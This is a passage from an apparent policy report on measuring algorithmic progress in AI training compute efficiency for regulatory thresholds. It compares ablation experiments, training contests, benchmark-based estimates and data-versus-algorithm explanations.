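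Reports from the largest developers would not be enough, however. Developers have tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and a regulator who saw only models above a high threshold would have few smaller ones for comparison. The method is also poorly suited to measuring recent progress. Both studies assume a constant rate of progress because they have too little data to estimate a changing one, and Ho and colleagues say that theirs cannot give reliable figures for short periods. Both also assume that all developers have equally good methods on a given date, which is plainly untrue. A regulator could use this method to estimate the average rate over a decade but would struggle to tell whether progress had doubled in speed last year, which might be the reason for changing a threshold.

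### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what changes. In an ablation experiment, the researcher trains one model with a full set of modern methods and another with one of those methods replaced by its older equivalent. If the first model reaches a certain loss after 10^18 operations and the second needs 1.5 × 10^18, the newer method reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.5, at least at that scale.

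Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, by adding modern methods to an old model. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits. As Ho and colleagues recount, he gave it a newer loss function, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and newer safeguards against memorising the training data. The error rate fell by 60% without any change in the network's size. This shows that the methods matter, but it does not measure the gain in compute efficiency. To measure that, researchers have to train both versions at several levels of compute and compare how much each needs to reach the same result.

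Some innovations, called scale-dependent, have no single gain to measure because their gain changes with the amount of compute. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network, and according to Erdil and Besiroglu it performed poorly, although the same design does very well in large models. Testing such an innovation at one scale can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its gain at another.

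Innovations also interact. Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet, an efficient image classifier, to learn at all without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Taken literally, this means batch normalisation has an infinite gain, but they suspected that the network could have learned without it if they had chosen the starting values more carefully. The measured gain therefore depends on how hard the researcher tries to make the older method work, which may include finding a different learning rate for it.

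A regulator would need much more access for this method than for a statistical model: the training code, the data or a close substitute, and engineers who can retune the model after every change. It would not need a long series of past models or a benchmark that lasts for years. The main obstacle is the cost of testing at a relevant scale. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million a run, testing ten innovations separately at the EU's threshold would cost about $70 million on top of the original run. Researchers work at much smaller scales. According to Epoch AI, the main study of this kind for language models, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 operations, which is one ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

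### Timed contests on fixed hardware

In a contest, the organisers fix the chips and the target, and entrants compete to reach the target fastest. AlgoPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, focuses on the training algorithm. Its current version has nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of MRI scans. Entrants can choose the optimiser, the order of the data and the number of examples the model processes at once, but cannot change the architecture. An entry scores well if it comes close to the fastest time on many tasks, and it scores nothing on any task where it misses the target.

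The first competition drew 18 entries from ten teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the main category, an optimiser called Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster than a well-tuned standard method. In the self-tuning category, where entrants cannot adjust settings by hand for each task, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the standard method, by about 8%. These gains are small compared with a yearly factor of 2.7, but the contest covers only one part of the training process.

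*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for 13 self-tuning entries. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, a recent optimiser that extends the widely used AdamW with a longer memory of past adjustments. However, its settings phased in the longer memory over 500,000 training steps, and the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The new feature was therefore barely used, and a carefully tuned version of the older method in effect took second place. An AdEMAMix entry that did use the feature came twelfth. A regulator that judged the algorithms by name would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was more advanced.

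The ranking also depends on where the organisers set the targets. Muon, another recent optimiser, came sixth, but it would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. Kasimbeg and colleagues also examined why one version of Muon scored 0.42 and another only 0.28. Even in this tightly controlled contest, the value of one improvement depended on the others. For example, dividing part of the calculation among the chips, instead of having each chip repeat it, added 0.017 to the score with one set of settings and 0.040 with another.

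The NanoGPT speedrun has looser rules. Entrants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change both the architecture and the training algorithm, as long as the model uses no more than about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

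That is equivalent to a steady gain of about 6.5 times a year, but progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July. The first eight months therefore brought a 15-fold gain and the next 14 months only a twofold one. Nobody had yet tried hard to speed up the starting code, so much of the early gain probably came from applying known methods. An annual rate for the whole period mixes this catching-up with new discoveries.

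More recent records can improve on earlier ones by very little. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants change little besides the optimiser. After about 10,000 training runs, the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

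Speedrun results may not carry over well to large models. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, adds that the contest does not capture effects that depend on scale and that entrants exploit peculiarities of the benchmark. Kasimbeg and colleagues object that an entry can change the architecture and the optimiser together, so its result does not show which change helped. They add that such short runs may be a misleading guide to longer ones.

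Contests also measure time, while compute thresholds count operations. Speedrun entrants have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the model, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Prices are an even less direct measure of algorithmic progress, because they also reflect better and cheaper chips. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73, or 600-fold in seven years, and chips account for part of that fall. A law that adjusted operation counts for algorithmic progress would need the saving in operations alone, so contest organisers would have to record operations as well as time.

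A regulator could set up such a contest with existing tools, since AlgoPerf already has fixed hardware, fixed tasks and public code. It would need a sizeable computing budget, because scoring the 18 entries in the first competition took about 49,000 hours of computing on eight-chip machines, equivalent to running one machine for more than five years. Developers would also have to hand over their methods. Academics and hobbyists do so willingly, but a leading AI company has little reason to enter an algorithm that gives it an advantage over its competitors. Without a legal duty to take part, the contest would measure only the methods that developers choose to share.

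## How fast do algorithms improve, and can the estimates be trusted?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 2.7-fold each year. They based this on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. Since late 2025, researchers have estimated the rate from newer models, mostly using tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Most of the new estimates are higher, and they vary widely.

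*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of about 6 a year. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at which models had reached a given score with the least compute. He estimated a factor of 16 or 57 a year, depending on how he averaged. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in February 2026, found that they ranged from about 1.1 to 300 a year, and gave 10 as his best guess. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models to separate the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates to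 estimate how fast the cost of running a model on a fixed task is falling.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Effect of compute taken from three families of Meta's LLaMA models | 6 times among the most capable models, 9 times among the most efficient | 1 to 50, and 3 to 40 |
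| Scher, December 2025 | Models from March 2023 to September 2025, average of ten benchmarks | Lines fitted to record-low compute | 16 times (median) or 57 times (weighted mean); his forecast is 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%, for the forecast) |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Published estimates | Personal judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, February 2026 | 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, one main benchmark | Regression on compute, date and developer | 7.5 times over the whole period, or roughly 3.5 times a year | – |
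| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four earlier estimates | Weighted average, for the compute used to run models | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |

The yearly figure for Mertens and colleagues is based on an assumed gap of about 20 months between the midpoints of their first and last groups of models.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. The low end comes from the 2024 study of text prediction and the high end from Scher's benchmark scores, so part of the gap comes from measuring different things.

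### Lines through a handful of models

Scher took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten common benchmarks. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on) he then:

1. found the first model in the data to reach that score;
2. picked out every later model that reached it with less compute than any model before;
3. plotted these record-holders by date and compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line.

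The slope of the line is the yearly fall in compute. The line for a score of 20, for example, runs through eight models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2025. It drops 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 8.6.

The line based on eight models released over more than two years is fairly reliable, but many of the others are based on less data. The line at a score of 50 is based on two record-holding models released five weeks apart, and it implies a factor of 2.1 a year. The line at 45 is based on six released within seven months, and it implies a factor of about 30,000 a year. Scher gave the line at 50 no weight but counted the line at 45 about as heavily as most of the others. Without the line at 45, his weighted mean falls from 57 to about 25 while the median stays near 16, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

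The line at a score of 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with perhaps a tenth of the compute. xAI had probably made up for less efficient methods with a very large training run, since the field's methods did not improve tenfold in a week. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the weighted mean fell only to 44, so these two models do not explain the high result on their own. The estimate from a single line can still depend heavily on individual models. Three models define the line at a score of 10, and leaving out one of them can change the yearly factor from 70 to 1.2 or to 10 million.

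The lines for low scores also start too high. GPT-4 scored 21.5, but it is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10 and 15 as well, because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have no usable compute estimates. A later developer who reaches 5 with little compute therefore gets credit for using less compute than a model that was far better than a score of 5 requires.

Two models can also be compared directly, without fitting a trend line. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and did better on most tests. This 11-fold reduction in training compute is close to Scher's higher figure. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as much text on the same index. Scher estimates that running the index at market prices cost about $38 with the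 newer model and $3.40 with the older one. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for the larger models from which Alibaba distilled the newer one.

Scher is more cautious in his forecast than in his headline result. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. He expected that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but his 80% interval ran from a tenth of that amount to ten times that amount.

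### A slope from twelve LLaMA models

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the same kind of line-fitting, got yearly factors between 2 and 400 with a median of about 10, and put the results in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable. Their main estimate uses many benchmarks at once. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the two determine the score:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

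Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The fit estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

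A second equation brings in training compute, F:

C = k × log(F) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and b represents the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. The researchers had enough information for only three such families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

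Small changes in k have a large effect on the estimate because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs from the older families. They trusted it less but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also calculated k from every model with a compute estimate, which gave a factor of only 2.7. That figure is probably too low, because a single fit across all models attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute.

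The whole estimate therefore depends on 12 models from one company. This is arguably a weaker basis than Scher's, although the procedure is more careful.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's lines, like any comparison at a fixed score, measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress, the improvement in methods that lets the leading developers do something new, is much harder to observe. Measuring it directly would require training a model with 2023 methods and enough compute to match the best model of 2025, and nobody has a reason to pay for that. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, or fit equations like the one above.

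Catch-up can be faster for reasons that have little to do with new ideas. Once a strong model exists, other developers can distil it. They also know that the capability is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it.

Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a government that wants to know when a small company or a criminal group could reproduce last year's best model. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. If the required compute falls tenfold a year and chip prices stay the same, matching the resulting model would cost about $700,000 after two years. If the required compute falls only threefold a year, it would still cost nearly $8 million, beyond the means of most amateurs.

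Frontier progress matters to a government that wants to know what the largest developers will be able to do next, including with the chips they already have. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at constant compute. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, better methods account for a little over half of the improvement.

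Mertens and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the frontier. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute, and find that growth in compute is enough to explain the whole improvement between the first and last of their top models. This result is doubtful because of where they start. The best early model in their data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. They calculate that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates growth of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, or around 25-fold in two years. Overstating the growth in compute leaves less improvement for better methods to explain. Their data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were only beginning to spread.

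The results below the frontier are less open to this objection. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. If each fall took about two years, the yearly factors are 7 and roughly 90. A government worried about proliferation would want the larger estimate, because the most efficient small developer reaches a given capability first, but a single mistaken entry could also distort that estimate more.

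### Missing compute figures, unsuitable tests

Errors in outsiders' estimates of undisclosed training compute do not cancel out in a method that looks for record lows. Recording a model's compute as a tenth of the true amount may make it the record-holder and distort the trend line, while recording it as ten times too much usually drops the model from the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated an improvement of about 200 times a year, largely because of faulty entries for a couple of small models.

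Missing models also affect the estimates. OpenAI's o1 would probably have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute, but there was no good estimate of the compute it used. The trend line therefore starts with a less efficient model.

Benchmarks also make the estimates less reliable, because a test cannot be used to rank new models that all pass it or old models that all fail it. Placing many benchmarks on one scale helps, but it does not correct for developers who train specifically for popular tests. Anson Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other work. The index that Scher used also gives considerable weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to complete a job. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models look inefficient partly because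 their developers had other aims.

Post-training can push the estimates in either direction. Scher's scores come from finished models, usually at their highest reasoning effort, while his compute figures mostly cover pre-training. He therefore counts the gains from post-training without the compute it used, which makes the compute savings look too large. He expects the missing share of compute to be under 10% for most models, but it was much larger for some, such as xAI's Grok 4. The 2024 study errs in the other direction because it measured text prediction, which leaves out nearly everything that post-training contributes. Anson Ho means his figure of 10 to include post-training, but he says there is too little public data to work out a reliable trend for it.

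### Are all laboratories equally good?

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the 2024 study's assumption that all developers have equally good methods can distort its result.

Researchers can misjudge algorithmic progress if they assume that companies have equally good methods in a given year. Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same year, one using excellent methods and little training data, the other using poor methods and a lot of data. A researcher who assumes their methods are equal will conclude that extra data hardly helps, and will credit too much of the improvement from year to year to better methods. The estimate of algorithmic progress will then be too high. If instead the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the researcher will credit data with part of what the methods achieved,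 and the estimate will be too low.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence about the size of the error. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, loss falls with additional data with an exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's equation has an exponent of about 0.04. The estimated exponential growth rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so using 0.37 would make the rate about nine times smaller. The halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the yearly factor would drop from 2.7 to about 1.1.

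Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year. When the quality of methods and the amount of data correlated at 0.5, the estimate was 16.5%, and when they correlated at −0.5, it was 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated companies differ, but moderate correlations are enough to cause serious errors. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

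There is now direct evidence that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues compared major developers with a group of small ones and found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one company, after adjusting for date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. These gaps are larger than most estimates of a year's algorithmic progress.

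The newer studies deal with this only partly. Ho, Denain and colleagues measure the effect of compute within families that share the same methods, which avoids the confusion in Whitfill's example but leaves them with 12 models. Mertens and colleagues allow each company a fixed advantage, so they miss any change in that advantage over time. Scher's lines do not require an estimate of what extra data or compute achieves, but when an efficient company follows an inefficient one, as Anthropic followed xAI at a score of 45, a difference between companies appears as progress over time. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, but these would be expensive at the scale regulators care about.

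### Doing an old task cheaply and doing a new one

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that most of these figures combine. Efficiency is how much useful output AI produces per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. Tadepalli applies this distinction to AI research to examine whether AI systems could keep accelerating that research without more chips or staff.

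Neither kind of improvement can replace the other in this model. If AI can do half of the tasks in a research project, people still have to do the other half, even if the AI becomes a hundred times cheaper to run. If AI learns to do nearly all of the tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the same chips have to handle more work. In Tadepalli's example, adding more first-year computing students to a large group would not produce the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

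The division differs from the one between catch-up and frontier progress, because doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency even if no model has ever done it so well. The table's efficiency rate of 2.5 times a year is for the compute used to run models. Half the weight in that estimate goes to the prices of openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three studies of training, one of which counts only gains that do not depend on scale.

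Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes roughly 46% of that growth to better algorithms. Uncertainty about the efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether self-sustaining acceleration would occur, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. Efficiency is supposed to be easier to observe than capability, since the task stays the same.

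A regulator who tracked only the compute needed to match an old test score could therefore miss the changes that matter most. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model took far less compute to train but cost more to use at market prices. The first reasoning models mattered mainly because they could solve problems that earlier models could not, and a regulator would hardly see that from a drop in the compute needed for an easy test.

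### What a rule could rest on

There is good evidence that algorithms are improving. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Anson Ho calculates from this that the required compute fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. The Qwen models show an even faster fall over a shorter time. These cases are hard to reconcile with a yearly factor of 1.1, at least for finished models since 2023, although Whitfill's criticism may still apply to the earlier period and to text prediction. Ho adds that different approaches all give several-fold yearly gains. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies use overlapping sets of models and often the same uncertain compute figures.

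His range of 2 to 50 fairly describes the evidence but is probably too wide for a formula. Over three years, an annual factor of 2 compounds to 8, a factor of 10 to 1,000, and a factor of 50 to 125,000. A law that adjusted a compute count automatically each year would have to use a single rate, and a company that became regulated as a result could reasonably challenge the choice. The law would also have to specify whose progress to count, since the same data can give a factor of 7 for major developers and perhaps 90 for everyone.

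A duty to review the rules every year needs much less evidence. It is justified if the required compute probably falls by half or more each year, and almost all of the estimates support that. Mandatory compute reports that included post-training could let regulators track catch-up progress at a few chosen scores. Regulators still could not learn from them what older methods could have achieved with today's compute, so frontier progress would remain uncertain even with complete records.

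## How much of the measured progress comes from algorithms?

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers usually work out how much of the improvement in models extra compute can explain, and credit the rest to better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this method to estimate a total gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000 times by 2023, but they did not trace most of it to particular inventions. If better algorithms saved that much compute, researchers should be able to find the savings by examining the parts of a modern model.

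### Taking a Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute each version needed to bring the loss down to 5.3, the lowest level every version could reach.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
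|---|---|---|
| Keeping signals in a steady range before each attention step | Doing so afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter | Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function that transforms signals inside each layer | GELU | 1.17 times |
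| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 times |

These gains are small, and multiplying them overstates their joint effect. The separate measurements of four newer methods implied that a Transformer using all of them would be 3.55 times as efficient as one built like the 2017 original, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

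They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At the same loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. This figure depends on how it is calculated. Individual training curves give 5.9, and curves fitted through many runs give 7.9.

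Some improvements are hard to test on tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures for them from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these together with the 6.3 gives about 60. Reaching 22,000 would take another factor of more than 350.

### Two changes that pay off at scale

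The missing gains may come from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. To look for such innovations, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 11 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million on a sample of web text. According to a summary by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

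The loss of each design followed a curve of the form:

loss − 1.9 = A / F^a

F is training compute, 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A is a constant. The exponent a, about 0.094 for the Transformer, determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. If the LSTM's exponent is b, an LSTM needs compute proportional to F^(a/b) to match a Transformer trained with compute F. The Transformer's gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows in proportion to F^(a/b − 1).

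The two measurements are enough for a rough estimate of that growth. Compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose 26 ÷ 6.3, or about 4.1-fold. Since log 4.1 ÷ log 30 is about 0.42, the gain grew with roughly the 0.42 power of compute, which implies an LSTM exponent of about 0.066. The gap between 0.094 and 0.066 looks minor, but it compounds over every further increase in compute. If the same relationship held up to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be:

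6.3 × (10^23 ÷ 10^15)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

By contrast, as compute grew, the modern Transformer with the post-2017 refinements in the table improved at almost the same rate as the version with older parts.

The second scale-dependent change was a new way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, with no change in architecture. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most additional compute into size. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, so tenfold each in this example. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than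 a quarter as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from this "Chinchilla rebalancing" by comparing the two formulas, without training models. They attribute the original mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team tested. Models trained with either formula perform similarly at those sizes, but the gap grows in larger runs.

For the largest runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimated gain is 725 times from the move to Transformers, 3.7 times from the rebalancing and 2.6 times from innovations that do not depend on scale. Multiplied together before rounding, these give about 6,930, within a factor of 3.2 of the earlier 22,000. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from logarithms. By that measure, the move to Transformers and the rebalancing, which both depend on scale and together give a factor of about 2,700,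 account for 89% of the total gain. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues put the share at "close to 90%".

If this is right, most of the smooth yearly improvement in earlier estimates came from developers using more compute on two old inventions, not from a steady supply of new ones.

### How far the line stretches

The weakness of the figure for 10^23 FLOP is that it extrapolates at least a million-fold beyond the measurements, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale, so an LSTM's disadvantage could grow faster in large runs or level off.

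The estimate also depends heavily on small differences in how the data are read. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the same experiments as showing a gain of 6 at about 10^15 FLOP and 28 at about 10^17. Extending a line through those two points to 10^23 gives a gain of only about 2,800, a fifth of the 14,000 above.

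Tuning could have a similar effect. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. If careful tuning raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.066 to 0.072, the 14,000 figure would fall to about 1,800.

Other errors would lead them to underestimate the importance of scale dependence. They gave mixture-of-experts designs a fixed gain of 2x, but Forethought cites two later studies that found the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates conflict, since a gain that grows with compute should be smaller at the smaller scale.

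It is also hard to decide which innovations depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classifies the most useful of DeepSeek's methods as compute-dependent, meaning that they work best at scale. A critic replying to it on the forum LessWrong objects that its experiments do not show whether the gains depend on compute at all.

The 14,000 figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement. The rise from 6 to 26 within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested is better supported, and it shows that an innovation need not have a single efficiency figure. It may also help explain why earlier estimates of the Transformer's gain ranged from 7.2 to 61.

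The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise alike. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to a standard dense Transformer, because it is always 2 times as high. A regulator could correctly report either growth rate for the same models.

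Developers with small budgets have also benefited less from the progress. Forethought puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400 times for developers who kept increasing their compute, and 155 times for one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at that scale at only 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over a decade. Their figure is hard to reconcile with their own experiments, because a line through their results of 6.3 and 26 times is already above 100 times at 10^18 FLOP.

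### Better data counted as better algorithms

Ho has another reason to doubt that algorithms explain all of the measured progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At his best guess of a tenfold gain each year, it should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and he does not think its changes in design can account for a gain that large.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of the difference comes from data, and Ho considers his argument the best case for that view. GPT-2's developers collected web pages linked from Reddit. Developers now filter and rewrite their text, generate some of it with other models, and select it for the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which sells training data made with human experts, has had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments for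 reinforcement learning. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, are the usual example of how much such data can improve a model.

Distillation is the clearest case of data that saves compute, though part of the saving appears only because the teacher model's training is not counted. DistilBERT, a 2019 model, took 3% as much training compute as its teacher, BERT. Including BERT's own training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute. Synthetic data generated by a larger model has the same problem, because the smaller model's compute count does not normally include the larger model's compute.

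*Pretraining progress is mostly data* separates the effect of data from that of other methods. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12. Replacing the GPT-2 recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

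The experimenters describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. Independent gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but the reported joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Better data and a better recipe may save some of the same compute. Noise could also explain part of the gap, because each combination in the full grid had only one training run.

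The result may not hold for large models. Small models have less capacity to spare for useless text, so they benefit more from careful selection. Forethought cites research in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The factor of 3.7 also understates the value of new recipes, since many of them are meant to keep large training runs from failing and do little for small ones. The experiment also did not test synthetic data, which is central to Millidge's argument.

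The choice of test matters here too. One of the text collections, the Pile, includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, but models trained on it scored much worse than models trained on the 2019 web pages. The experimenters were not surprised, since the tests ask questions in English, and patents and code may be of little use for answering them. A benchmark of programming problems might have reversed the order.

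The arguments about data and scale may both be right, because they may explain different estimates. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of web text, which better training data does little to improve. The faster, more recent estimates rely on benchmarks where developers can raise scores by training on material close to the test. Scale-dependent innovations could therefore explain much of the older rate of 2.7 times a year, and data could explain much of the higher benchmark rates.

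Ho is not convinced that either explanation fits the numbers. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. Scale dependence cannot easily explain why models improved over the past year, when training compute grew little. His best guess for the rate of progress, 10 times a year, is also far above the 2.23 times that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

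### Five kinds of progress under one name

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, thinks the usual estimates mix together things that behave differently. He sorts them into five groups:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he credits these with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
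- Methods that let a model handle long inputs. Byrnes thinks they matter a lot but has no figure for them.
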